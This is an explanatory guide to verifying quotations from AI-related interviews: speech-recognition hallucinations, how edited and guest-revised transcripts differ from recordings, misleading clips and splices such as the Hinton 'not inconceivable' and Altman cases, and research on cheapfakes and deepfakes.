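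Whisper is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other models on its output, which can pass Whisper's defects on to them. Whisper is also used in alignment podcasting. One LessWrong user transcribed an episode of a second podcast by AXRP's host by starting with Whisper's output and then going through all of it by hand.

Later researchers tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect Whisper's output. One version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9 per cent for the same version on a different set of sounds, and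 reduced it to 27.3 per cent by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers produced text for 25 to 29 per cent of noise recordings.

The rates of invented text vary too much with the choice of sounds to predict how often it appears in a podcast. They do show where to be suspicious, such as around theme music, applause and long silences. Word error rate can't measure invented text where nobody is speaking, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

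Transcription systems also invent text in the middle of real speech. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran seven systems on recordings of company earnings calls and selected 3,611 clips, mostly short, on which the systems disagreed strongly. Human annotators found words with no basis in the sound in 21 to 44 per cent of the clips, depending on the system. These rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because the researchers chose difficult audio. Noise also seems to increase invented text in newer models that combine speech recognition with a language model. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two such models seldom invented text for parliamentary speeches but did so in up to 20 per cent of cases on noisier phone calls.

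HALAS gives reason to doubt that reviewers will catch short inventions, although *Calm-Whisper* says they can recognise most inventions and filter them out. An invented sentence thanking viewers for watching may be easy to spot, but Barański and colleagues found invented words even in clips with an error rate as low as 6.25 per cent, and the most common inventions included "okay", "yeah" and "yes". In an interview, an invented "yes" after "So you think we're doomed?" would turn the host's suggestion into the guest's opinion. The best detector they tested on Whisper's output missed about 41 per cent of the affected clips, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms. Running the audio through the software twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, is an easy way to find some of the inventions, but a person still needs to check any quotation against the audio.

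### What to check by ear

Listeners make mistakes too. In one reader's corrections to the Bankless question-and-answer session, Yudkowsky says "this present feels full of human ingenuity", but Bensinger heard "this present field full of human ingenuity". In HALAS, the final annotator marked 14 per cent of examples as inaudible. It helps to play a doubtful passage several times, slowed down if necessary, and to write down what you hear before looking at the transcript again. If a word is still unclear, you can leave it out of the quotation or say that it is unclear.

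For any passage that a writer plans to quote, these are the things to check against the recording:

- Check every number, including whether it is "fifteen" or "fifty", whether it is one end of a range, and whether a condition follows it. Keep listening past the last word in the transcript in case the software cut off the ending.
- Listen for "not", "never", "no" and contractions such as "don't" and "can't". If the transcript has the speaker contradicting their known views, check these words first.
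- Check the names of people and organisations, and look up the spelling. If a name is inaudible and the context suggests who it was, put it in square brackets.
- Check technical terms, especially where the transcript has an ordinary word that doesn't quite fit. If the speaker used an ambiguous short form such as "crypto", quote it as spoken and explain the likely meaning outside the quotation.
- Identify the speaker at the start of the passage and at every change of voice. Short replies such as "yes" and "right" need particular care, because the software may have given them to the wrong person or made them up.

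## Edited transcripts and copies posted on forums

Most shows edit a transcript before publishing it, because few people want to read every "um". The editor usually corrects many of the transcription software's mistakes but also removes words the speaker said, and the published version seldom shows where. Once other sites copy the text, a reader may find several versions of the same answer, all in quotation marks.

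### Four grades of editing

A *verbatim* transcript includes every word, repetition, false start and "um". A *cleaned* transcript leaves out the fillers but keeps the speaker's sentences. According to UX Podcast's transcript style guide, for instance, the show's editors usually remove "erms" and repeated words, and correct grammar only where a sentence would otherwise be awkward to read. An editor who *rewrites for clarity* changes the sentences, perhaps by deleting a first attempt at an answer or merging two halves of a thought. In a transcript *revised by the guest*, the speaker has made or requested changes, and may have removed whole answers.

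| Grade | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Exact words, hesitations and self-corrections | The speaker's considered view, if they were improvising |
| Cleaned | What the speaker claimed, with hedges such as "probably" | How hesitantly they said it |
| Rewritten for clarity | The main point of an answer | Exact wording, and how sure the speaker was |
| Revised by the guest | The view the guest was willing to publish | What the guest said on the day |

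Fillers and hedges are often the same words. In "it's, like, thirty per cent", the "like" may mean nothing or it may mean "roughly", and an editor who deletes it assumes it means nothing. But the LessWrong user who transcribed an episode of the second podcast by AXRP's host kept the fillers at first, found the result very hard to read, and went through it again to remove them. The user explained that they wanted to convey the speakers' meaning accurately, not their literal words.

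### One answer before and after editing

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, discussed agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. He thought it would take about a decade to make them work as well as an employee or an intern. StationLM's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) includes what is evidently an automatic transcript, since it has "Andre Karpati" for his name and "cloud" for the AI model Claude. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, published an edited one. These fragments all come from the first three minutes:

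| Automatic transcript | Edited transcript | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "I just think that it will take a bad decade" | "It will take about a decade" | Mishearing corrected, "I just think" removed |
| "it just kind of feels like a ticket, I guess, to me" | "it just feels like a decade to me" | Mishearing corrected, two possible hedges removed |
| "They can do computer use" | "they can't do computer use" | Negation restored |
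| "a lot of some of the labs, I'm not actually sure who said this" | "I'm not actually sure who said this" | The labs removed |

The editing made the text more accurate in places. Karpathy was listing things that agents couldn't do, so "can" must be a mistake. "Tickets" must be one too, because it makes no sense as a measure of progress.

Removing "kind of" and "I guess" makes Karpathy's estimate of a decade sound firmer, but how much this matters depends on how he talks. In the same answer, the automatic transcript has "I guess I've been in AI for almost two decades", where "I guess" hardly expresses doubt. The edited version also keeps his remarks that he was relying on intuition and averaging things out, so readers of either version would learn that the decade was a rough personal estimate. However, the edited wording isn't evidence that he gave it without hesitation.

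Losing "some of the labs" is more serious. Karpathy was explaining where the phrase "the year of agents" came from. He apparently began to say "a lot of the labs", narrowed this to "some of the labs", and then admitted that he wasn't sure who had said it. The edited version keeps only the last of these, and its "they" refers to nobody in particular. It still has him saying that the industry over-predicts, but it doesn't support citing him as tracing the phrase to the AI labs. A writer who wanted to do that would have to check the video, both for the missing words and because this comparison assumes that StationLM's software transcribed the small words correctly.

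Other writers tend to quote the edited text because it's easy to find and pleasant to read. The day after the interview came out, Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, quoted the description of an agent as an employee or intern in Patel's edited wording, without the "I guess" in the automatic version. In both transcripts, Karpathy calls the problems tractable, surmountable and still difficult. The quotation at the top of Patel's page leaves out "surmountable", and Fortune (2025) left out "tractable", neither marking the cut. These two cuts are harmless because the words mean nearly the same thing. The title, "AGI is still a decade away", needs more care, because in the passage under that heading Karpathy was talking about agents and didn't use the term AGI in giving his estimate.

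### What shows tell their readers

Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* includes the same warning about errors as his Pichai transcript. It also links each timestamp to the matching point in the video, which helps more than the warning because a reader can check a sentence in seconds.

Stanford's business school gives a fuller notice with its interview of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. According to McDowell (2026), the transcript is machine-generated and lightly edited for clarity, and it may contain errors or omissions. In it, Amodei talks about learning from social media companies' mistakes and considering "the other things that might not go wrong". She probably said "now", since the sentence makes little sense with "not".

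The article above that transcript quotes her in slightly different words. In the transcript, she says of leaving OpenAI, "I think we're running towards something", and describes safety and responsibility as "the kind of forefront" of the founders' work. The article omits "I think", changes "we're" to "we were", and puts the values "at the forefront". A writer who copies the article's version is therefore quoting a further edit of an already edited transcript, even though the fuller text is on the same page.

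On AXRP's *About* page, Filan names the person who helps with transcription and the people who have edited the podcast, but doesn't say whether guests may revise their remarks. Anyone who needs to know can write to the feedback address on that page.

Patel seems to have prepared his transcripts in different ways. In his *Dwarkesh Podcast* notes for an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, he called the transcript "human edited". Later, under the username dwarkeshsp, he published a script that sends a recording to a transcription service and then has Google's Gemini produce a more readable version. *Gemini Transcriber*, a public web tool, works in the same two steps. The script's prompt puts readability ahead of verbatim accuracy, with instructions to remove self-corrections completely and turn indirect or rambling responses into direct statements.

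In the earlier example, a guest says thirty, adds that this holds only if nobody slows down, and settles on "overall maybe fifteen". An AI following these instructions might write, "Overall, I'd put it at fifteen." This version keeps the final answer and prevents a hurried reader from quoting the thirty by mistake. But it omits the condition, and also the "maybe", which someone compiling probability estimates would want to keep.

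The script doesn't show which episodes Patel used it for. In his transcript, Karpathy still says he has been in AI for almost two decades, then corrects this to about 15 years. The instructions call for removing that kind of correction, so either the AI missed it or someone edited the passage in another way. Neither the script nor the Zuckerberg notes include a rule about changes by guests.

### When guests revise their own words

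80,000 Hours is the most open about letting guests make changes. In a behind-the-scenes episode, its producer Keiran Harris said the show sends guests the transcript, cuts anything they want removed and lets them re-record sections. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that guests can see the questions in advance and drop any they dislike. The team also usually moves the most important or engaging sections closer to the start. The show credits people for content editing as well as audio work.

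Because of these practices, the published audio is itself edited. It may still be the primary recording, but a writer can't use it to show that a guest never mentioned something or that one answer came before another in the original conversation. If a guest seems to change their mind between minute 20 and minute 90, the editors may have put the two passages in that order. A re-recorded answer may also be more recent than the rest of the interview.

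Wiblin defends the approach by arguing that it gets guests to say more. Guests who can cut a clumsy sentence later can concentrate on explaining their views, he says, instead of weighing every word for fear that it will spread on social media. Harris thinks nervous guests will always be too cautious, because a bad mistake could be a disaster, while getting it right makes the interview only "15% better". Wiblin concedes that powerful people sometimes need to be asked hard questions, but he suspects that even a politician might reveal more under his rules.

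His argument works well when the question is what someone believes. A researcher who has read the transcript and left in an estimate of 20 per cent has had a chance to notice if it was wrong, which a guest on a live show never gets. The argument is weaker when the question is, for example, whether a company's executives are privately more worried than they admit, because a guest would cut the unguarded remark that might show this. Print journalism has the same trade-off. Language Log's *Quote approval and accurate quotation* acknowledges that public figures can use the right to approve quotations to shape a story, but sets this against how inaccurate unapproved quotations often are.

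The transcript of Patel's interview with Branwen is better evidence than the published audio. Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for predicting that AI would improve with scale, explains in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that he agreed to talk in August 2024 only if Patel didn't publish audio or video of him. The two of them prepared a transcript, rearranging some questions and removing padding. Patel later re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, and put an avatar in Painter's place. Any hesitation in the guest's voice is therefore Painter's. Anyone citing the interview should use the text and say that Branwen and Patel edited it.

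### Hansard and the Congressional Record

Parliaments had written rules for editing transcripts long before podcasts did. Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, describes itself as "substantially verbatim". It publishes a first version within about three hours of a speech and the full record the next morning. The House of Commons definition lets editors remove repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, provided the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech".

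A dispute in 1998 showed how hard it can be to decide whether an edit changes a speaker's meaning. Tony Blair, then prime minister, had answered a question about releasing prisoners in Northern Ireland with a single 73-word sentence, which the staff of Hansard, Parliament's official report, shortened. Peter Robinson, a Northern Irish member, complained that they had changed what Blair said by cutting the words "the answer to his question is yes". In a letter printed in Hansard, its editor, Ian Church, replied that his staff had made the cut without any request from Blair. He agreed that leaving out a complete sentence that said yes would have been a matter of substance, but said these words were only part of a longer sentence and the sense hadn't changed. The Speaker listened to the tape and sided with Church, although the House doesn't let anyone use tapes to cast doubt on the official report.

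Robinson still had a point. Someone who says "yes" accepts the terms of the question, while the rest of Blair's sentence stated his position in his own terms. A historian who wanted to know exactly what Blair had agreed to would need the tape, whatever its status in the House.

Podcasts could borrow rules from other parliaments. The Scottish Parliament's *About the Official Report* gives speakers 20 days to suggest corrections, after which the text no longer changes. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors stay closer to the exact words when the subject is politically sensitive, and mostly leave committee witnesses' words alone, even when the wording is confusing. A podcast could follow the same principle by tidying the small talk and leaving every stated probability verbatim.

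Official records can also omit remarks. In *Unfit for Hansard?*, Feldman (2025) quotes a Speaker of the Commons who announced in January 2008 that two remarks would be removed from the permanent record, and notes that Canada, Australia and New Zealand have expunged remarks too.

The US Congressional Record can include speeches that nobody gave, because members of Congress may get permission to "revise and extend" their remarks and insert text they never read out. House rules allow only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to words actually spoken on the floor. The Record prints inserted House speeches in a different typeface, so a writer should check the typeface before claiming that a member "said" something.

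### Altered quotations in court and in newspapers

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the US Supreme Court set out a test for when changed words inside quotation marks count as false in American libel law. The writer Janet Malcolm had taped several interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson and attributed long passages to him in quotation marks in the magazine. Masson sued, claiming that she had altered some of his words and made up others. Because he was a public figure, he had to show that she knew the quotations were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

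In Masson's libel suit against Malcolm, the US Supreme Court decided that deliberately changing a speaker's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning", according to Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The Court explained that minor inaccuracies don't matter in libel law if a statement is substantially true. But it also held that readers could take the passages Malcolm put in quotation marks as real conversation, since nothing in the article suggested otherwise. Masson eventually lost. According to the American Journalism Review, a jury found two of the five disputed quotations false, but decided that Malcolm hadn't been reckless about one and that the other wasn't defamatory.

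Editors do well to ask whether an edit changed the meaning, but the legal test is too low a standard for citations because it exists to decide who owes damages. A court would be very unlikely to treat dropping "I guess" from Karpathy's estimate as a material change, yet someone studying how confident forecasters are would need those words.

Newspapers claimed to be stricter than the law. When an appeals court ruled for Malcolm in 1989, a Washington Post editor told the Los Angeles Times that "you do not change quotes" (*Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*). Research from the same decade suggests that journalists often changed them. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared published quotations with tape recordings. According to the Deseret News, 40 per cent of the quotations in national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates weren't verbatim,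 and other stories were even less accurate. In *Remembering and representing prose* (1989), Lehrer used newspaper quotations to study what people can remember word for word.

Lehrer counted any departure from the tape, so the figure isn't the share of quotations that misled anyone. One newspaper printed "landscaping" where the speaker had said "greenery", which hardly matters. Another writer changed "Spanish" to "Mexican", which could make a true statement false. Language Log's *Approximate quotations* considers most such changes innocent carelessness, but warns that tolerating them makes deliberate fabrication harder to police. Reporters can now check quotations from a debate against a video or searchable transcript, so the 1984 rate may no longer apply.

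Malcolm had a serious argument for editing, even if she applied it badly. She called the halting speech on her tapes "tape-recorderese", which the Indiana University Media School's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* explains as speech full of "ers", "uhs" and broken phrases. Printing an intelligent person's words exactly can make them look confused, which also misrepresents them. The school's *Supreme Court decides on the rules of the quotation game* argues that the lawsuit would probably never have got so far if Malcolm had let Masson read the profile before publication. Sending a guest the transcript offers the same protection, but it also lets the guest improve on what they said.

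### Crossposts, highlights and mirrors

On forums, it matters who posted the transcript. LessWrong hosts AXRP episodes that Filan posted himself, alongside transcripts by listeners who had no part in making the shows they transcribed. A transcript labelled as full may also have gaps. The listeners' transcript of Yudkowsky's Bankless interview has "Full Transcript" in its title, but it originally skipped several turns of the conversation.

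A crosspost is a copy of a text on a second site. The copies are identical at first, but a correction to one may not reach the other, as happened for months with the Bankless transcript. Authors can also add to their own copies. Branwen's version of the Patel interview includes later comments in square brackets, one of which begins "An example I'd give now". Someone who missed the brackets could quote it as something Branwen told Patel in 2024. Other brackets only clarify a reference, so the brackets alone don't show when he wrote the words inside.

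Highlights can mislead even when every word in them is correct. In an AXRP interview published by Filan, Paul Christiano said that failing at alignment "maybe makes the future, in my guess 10% or 20% worse". Read alone, this seems to mean that if alignment fails, people lose only a fifth of the future's value. Filan asked whether he meant that, and Christiano said no, because the figure already included the chance that alignment succeeds. If it failed as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100 per cent. A highlight that ended before Filan's question would make Christiano sound far less worried about failed alignment than he was, even if it kept his "maybe" and "in my guess".

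Selected quotations may also be less accurate than the transcript below them. StationLM's list of quotations from the Karpathy interview includes his remark about the decade of agents but omits "in my mind", which appears at the start of the sentence in StationLM's own transcript.

Mirrors, sites that republish another site's pages, can keep text that the original publisher has since corrected. The quickest check is to search each copy for a phrase that the correction changed. If no correction is listed, a reader can compare the numbers, names and negations in the passage they want to quote across copies, and look for the date of the last edit. An older copy shows what readers saw at the time, but it isn't necessarily the better record of what the speaker said.

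### Which version to cite

Writers quoting a speaker's exact words should check the quotation by ear against the primary recording and cite that recording. To describe the speaker's view, they should cite the current transcript from whoever made the recording. If the guest revised the transcript, they should cite the revised text and note the revision, because approving a statement is different from having said it.

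A forum copy is worth citing only if the publisher has no transcript or the copy is demonstrably more accurate, as Bensinger's corrected Bankless transcript was. Linking to that copy rather than to the original lets readers find the quoted wording, and saving an archived version keeps that wording available if someone edits the copy.

A recording and its revised transcript sometimes differ on a point your argument depends on. Suppose a guest says 30 per cent on the audio and the revised transcript has 20. The transcript is the better source for what the guest believed after thinking it over, and the recording is the better source for what listeners heard. A careful writer gives both figures and doesn't assume that the guest changed their mind, since they may have misspoken.

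## Short clips and what they leave out

A clip can mislead even when it reproduces a speaker's words without the mishearings of an automatic transcript or the tidying of an edited one. Whoever made the clip chose where it starts and stops, and viewers can't hear what came before or after.

### What a cut can remove

Suppose a podcast guest says that, to keep things simple, she'll assume for the next hour that governments do nothing about AI. Half an hour later, the host asks what would happen if a company built superintelligence with today's methods. "Oh, then we're toast," she says, laughing. "Seriously, maybe one in three." Someone then posts a clip of only "Oh, then we're toast," which leaves out her assumption, the host's question and her estimate.

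Without the question, viewers don't know that "then" refers to an imagined case. They also miss her actual estimate, which comes in the next sentence. They may miss the laugh too, if the clip stops early or they read the captions with the sound off. The missing assumption about governments is the hardest to notice. Viewers might infer from "then" that a question was cut, but nothing in the clip indicates a condition from half an hour earlier, and even a two-minute clip would leave it out.

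A cut can also remove the subject of a remark. During Joe Biden's campaign for president, a Twitter user posted a clip that made him sound proud of America's European heritage. In it he said "Our culture is not imported from some African nation", and the caption was about America's European identity. Quartz's *The Biden video reminds us malicious edits still beat deepfakes* explains that Biden was talking about a culture of domestic violence and criticizing America's tolerance of it, which he traced to English common law.

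### Cuts, splices and synthetic speech

A *plain cut* takes one continuous passage from a recording and leaves it unchanged. A *splice* joins passages that were apart, so viewers hear sentences in a sequence that nobody spoke. In *synthetic* audio or video, software generates or alters the voice or face, and the speaker may never have said the words.

Splicing is often innocent. The producers of 80,000 Hours, for example, rearrange sections of their interviews and tell listeners they do. Splicing misleads when it changes the meaning and viewers take the result for continuous speech.

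Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC broadcast a Panorama documentary about Donald Trump that joined two parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, the day of the Capitol riot. In the edit, a line about walking to the Capitol was followed immediately by "fight like hell". The two parts were more than 50 minutes apart, according to the German broadcaster DW. Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025) reported that critics also objected to the omission of his call for peaceful protest. In November 2025 the BBC apologised, but denied that Trump had a case for defamation. In its statement, quoted in GB News' *BBC issues grovelling apology after doctoring Donald Trump speech TWICE*, the BBC accepted that the edit had "unintentionally created the impression that we were showing a single continuous section".

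People who know a speech well can notice a splice when they hear it. Two years before the Panorama programme, Mick Mulvaney, Trump's former chief of staff, objected on air to a similar BBC edit and told the presenters that the "fight like hell" line came later (*BBC accused of misleading viewers on Trump speech*, in The Anglo-Celt). But people who expose a bad edit can also misquote the original. The Panorama edit became public through a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC. Ball points out in *The error at the heart of Trump's BBC attack* that Prescott had heavily edited Trump's words too, while presenting them as what Trump "actually said".

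Studying a clip more closely may not help, because every frame of a cut or splice can be genuine. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could find the evidence elsewhere. They collected 222 misleading videos, most made by professional editors, and kept only those that two leading models had failed to see through from the video alone. Nine models then searched the web for related footage and compared it with each video. The best, GPT-5.5, identified 61 per cent of the false points and fully explained 43 per cent of the videos. It fully explained 60 per cent of the videos with something important removed, but only 36 per cent of those with the order of events reversed. With synthetic material, it identified at most 17 per cent of the false points.

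These cases were deliberately hard, and many showed sport, product reviews or daily life. The system also compared still frames. Interviews should be easier because a reader can search for the words, and newer models may do better. But a clip may be incomplete even if a model detects nothing wrong with it.

### Hinton's "not inconceivable"

On 25 March 2023, CBS published Brook Silva-Braga's interview with Geoffrey Hinton. Near the end of a discussion of AI's dangers, Silva-Braga introduced what he called the most pointed version of the question and told Hinton he could laugh it off or not answer. He then asked what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on that.

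"It's somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," Hinton said, and laughed. He went on, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He added that if people were sensible they would try to develop AI so that this didn't happen, but that he worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible.

News reports kept the words "not inconceivable" but varied the context around them. RICentral's *Artificial intelligence 'godfather' on AI possibly wiping out humanity* used them in its headline. Its summary applied them to AI wiping out humanity, but its first sentence applied them to the much weaker claim that AI could develop to the point where it "poses a threat". Hinton's "it" referred to what Silva-Braga had asked about, so writers who left out the question had to say themselves what "it" was.

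BGR's *AI Pioneer Admits There Is A Small Chance* also supplied a probability. According to the article, Hinton thought the threat wasn't massive and didn't expect extinction, but he had said neither in his answer. His phrase "not inconceivable" fits any probability above zero, including a high one, and he had just declined to narrow the range.

CNBC came closer in May 2023. In a passage that a reader posted in the comments at The Bulwark, its reporter included the question about the chances of AI wiping out humanity and the words "That's all I'll say", so readers can see that Hinton was holding back. The passage leaves out Silva-Braga's request for a number and the joke about naught and 100 per cent, so readers can't tell that Hinton had refused to give a number.

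The LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, written after several people shared articles that lacked the context, transcribes the exchange from 25:52 in the video, nearly two minutes before the answer at 27:40. Silva-Braga asks whether Hinton shares the concern that AI much smarter than people could be massively dangerous, and Hinton says, "I do a bit." He then turns to politics and says that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons "right away" if he had them. The post suggests this might explain why the final answer ended with the political system.

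The restored exchange also makes Hinton's laugh easier to interpret. Silva-Braga had offered him the choice of laughing or not answering, and Hinton more or less did both. His range was therefore a joking, polite refusal to give an estimate, and a compiler who entered "0–100%" beside his name would misreport it as one.

The post concluded that Hinton seemed more worried about people misusing AI than about well-meaning developers losing control of it, but that the interview didn't show whether he put the chance of extinction above 1 per cent or above 10. He might have had a substantial number in mind and not wanted it on the record. This caution was sensible, because within weeks Hinton was speaking of "a significant chance" that AI would wipe out humanity, in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, and he later gave a figure of more than 50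 per cent. Both statements are compatible with what he told CBS but hard to reconcile with BGR's "small chance".

Even the post omits some words, which its author marked with an ellipsis in square brackets just before the remark about Putin and weapons. Readers can at least see where the cut is and go to that point in the video, which they can't do with an unmarked clip.

### Altman on the end of the world

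Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made his best-known remark about AI risk in 2015, months before he co-founded the company. He was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Mike Curtis, an Airbnb executive, interviewed him on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference. Weinberger (2015) published the remark the same day in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, as one of Altman's "most choice thoughts". In Weinberger's version, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would appear in the meantime.

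Weinberger replaced Curtis's question with the label "On the growing artificial intelligence market" and did not indicate how Altman had said the line or how the audience took it. Within days, Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, copied the quotation from Weinberger's article to the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, and commented that Altman "didn't pull any punches". Later writers disagreed about the tone. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, described the remark as "at least partially in jest", while Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* cited it as an example of Altman being "especially candid". The quotation has since gone viral again as a mic-drop line, which Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complained about.

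The wording varies too. In TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world*, Altman says he thinks AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and the great companies are "created with serious machine learning". This version is probably closer to what he said, because people who copy a quotation tend to drop words like "sort of" rather than add them. It also suggests that somebody went back to a recording. A writer looking for that recording can search for the conference, year and interviewer, along with "serious machine learning", which is a better search phrase than the famous half of the sentence because it appears on far fewer pages.

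TechRadar's writer says that Altman "joked", but doesn't describe his voice or any laughter. Until someone listens to the session, the case for a joke rests mainly on his wording, which does support it. He hedges his prediction of the end of the world three times, then offers good companies as a consolation. But Weinberger's next item reports him saying that if he were Barack Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. He was most likely joking about a danger he took seriously.

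Laughter on the recording would confirm that Altman was joking, and a flat delivery to a silent room would make that less likely. Neither would show how likely he thought the end of the world was. The line is fair evidence that he was talking about catastrophic risk in public in 2015, but its "probably" shouldn't be read as a p(doom) above 50 per cent.

### Experiments on misleading clips

In 2005, before most people watched video online, the psychologist Matthew McGlone published articles on out-of-context quotation, which he called "contextomy". His research suggested that a false impression can persist even after people read the quotation in its original context. If so, someone who has already seen a clip of "it's not inconceivable" may hear the full exchange differently from someone who hears the question first.

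To compare kinds of misleading video, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrian adults one of four versions of a social media post with a clip of up to 25 seconds. In the clip, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, talked about the importance of Christianity in Europe. One group saw it with an accurate caption. A second saw the same clip with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw that caption on a version spliced with real audio from other interviews, in which she said that Christian refugees were welcome. The fourth saw the same caption on a deepfake, in which an imitator provided the voice and an app altered her lips to match.

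Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how credible the post was and how much they agreed with the false claim that von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Spliced clip, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 |

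(The article gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals for all three comparisons with the other versions imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

People found the splice less credible than the accurate post but believed the false claim more. The increase in belief was modest, about 0.8 of a point, and there was no effect for three other false statements about the EU. The splice's effect also didn't differ significantly from that of the real clip with the false caption, so the experiment doesn't show that the splice did more harm than the caption alone. Only the deepfake clearly lowered people's opinion of von der Leyen's integrity. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes another experiment, with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, which also found that deepfakes damage politicians' reputations,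 even when viewers realise that the videos are fake.

Experiments have mostly found that misleading video persuades people no more than the same falsehood in writing. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, on real footage edited or put in a false context. The edited videos were no more credible than text or still images, but they could mislead people when other users had endorsed them. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, likewise found no credibility advantage for video in two experiments. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested 982 Americans and found that real video taken out of context was more credible than text when the subject was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not when it was the disappearance of flight MH370.

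None of these experiments used interviews about AI, and most involved politicians people may already have had opinions about. They still suggest that writers needn't treat a misleading clip as more persuasive than a misleading sentence. A false paraphrase of Hinton in a news report may do as much damage as a badly cut video of him.

### When a clip is better than a paraphrase

A clip can be much better than a paraphrase for establishing what someone said. Fifteen seconds of Hinton's answer would have let BGR's readers hear the laugh and notice that he gave no number. A clip of Fridman's exchange with Pichai would have shown which of them said 10 per cent, and anyone could have listened for the pause that the two transcripts of Pichai's answer leave in doubt. Clips saved by viewers may also outlast the full recording, which would matter for a talk like Schmidt's at Stanford.

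A paraphrase can convey a speaker's meaning better than a clip if its author has heard the whole conversation. "Hinton declined to give a number but didn't rule extinction out" is a more accurate account of his view in March 2023 than a clip of him saying "it's not inconceivable". A clip can avoid most of this problem if it starts with the question, runs until the subject changes, and comes with a link to the same point in the full recording. The link matters more now that software can imitate voices, because a familiar voice is no longer proof that the person spoke.

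### From a clip to its source

Clips often circulate without a link or a date, so the search has to start from the clip itself.

1. Save the clip, its web address, the name of the account that posted it and the date. Write down its length and its first and last words.
2. Search for words spoken in the clip, not words from the caption. If the caption is false, searching for it may only find more copies of the same false story.
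3. If that fails, use the picture. A logo, a studio or the interviewer's face may identify the show, and an image search on a single frame may find a longer upload.
4. Find the clip's first and last words in the fullest recording. If they are 20 seconds apart in the clip and several minutes apart in the recording, somebody has removed what came between. A difference of a second or two may only mean that an editor shortened the pauses. Compare the words in between as well, since a splice can bring in material from another occasion.
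5. Besides listening to what surrounds the passage, search the transcript for "assume", "suppose" and "if", to catch conditions that the speaker set much earlier.
6. If no recording contains the words, ask the show or the speaker whether they are genuine, and look for any public reply to the clip. Until someone confirms them, don't present them as the speaker's words, because the clip may be synthetic.
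7. Cite the recording and give the time at which the question begins, so that readers who follow the reference hear the question before the answer.

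## Notes and secondhand reports of unrecorded remarks

Heads of AI companies sometimes talk to developers, investors and researchers in private meetings that aren't recorded, and outsiders learn what they said only from people who were there. A writer can still cite such a remark, but has to tell readers whose notes or memory it depends on.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the head of an AI company tells guests at a private dinner, "I'd be surprised if we got through the decade without a serious accident, though I don't mean extinction." A guest named Ben takes notes. What a writer can say about the remark depends on how they learned of it.

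| Evidence | Good for | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the speaker has checked | The view she was willing to confirm | "In notes she approved, she expected a serious accident this decade, but not extinction" |
| Notes taken at the time | The main points of what she said | "According to Ben's notes, she expected a serious accident this decade" |
| Later memory | The subject, and roughly what she thought | "Ben recalled two years later that she had worried about accidents" |
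| A report of someone else's report | A lead to the witness | "Carla wrote that Ben had heard her predict an accident" |

Notes that the speaker has checked are the best evidence of her view, because she has had a chance to catch the note-taker's mistakes. But they may be worse evidence of what she said on the day, as with a transcript that a podcast guest has revised.

Few people can write as fast as others talk, so notes seldom support a long quotation. A reporter for the technology newsletter Platformer went to an on-the-record dinner with Altman in a restaurant so loud that his phone didn't pick up some of the conversation clearly. He warned readers that the quotations were short because he was relying on handwritten notes. Others can follow his example by putting quotation marks only around phrases that somebody wrote down word for word, and paraphrasing the rest.

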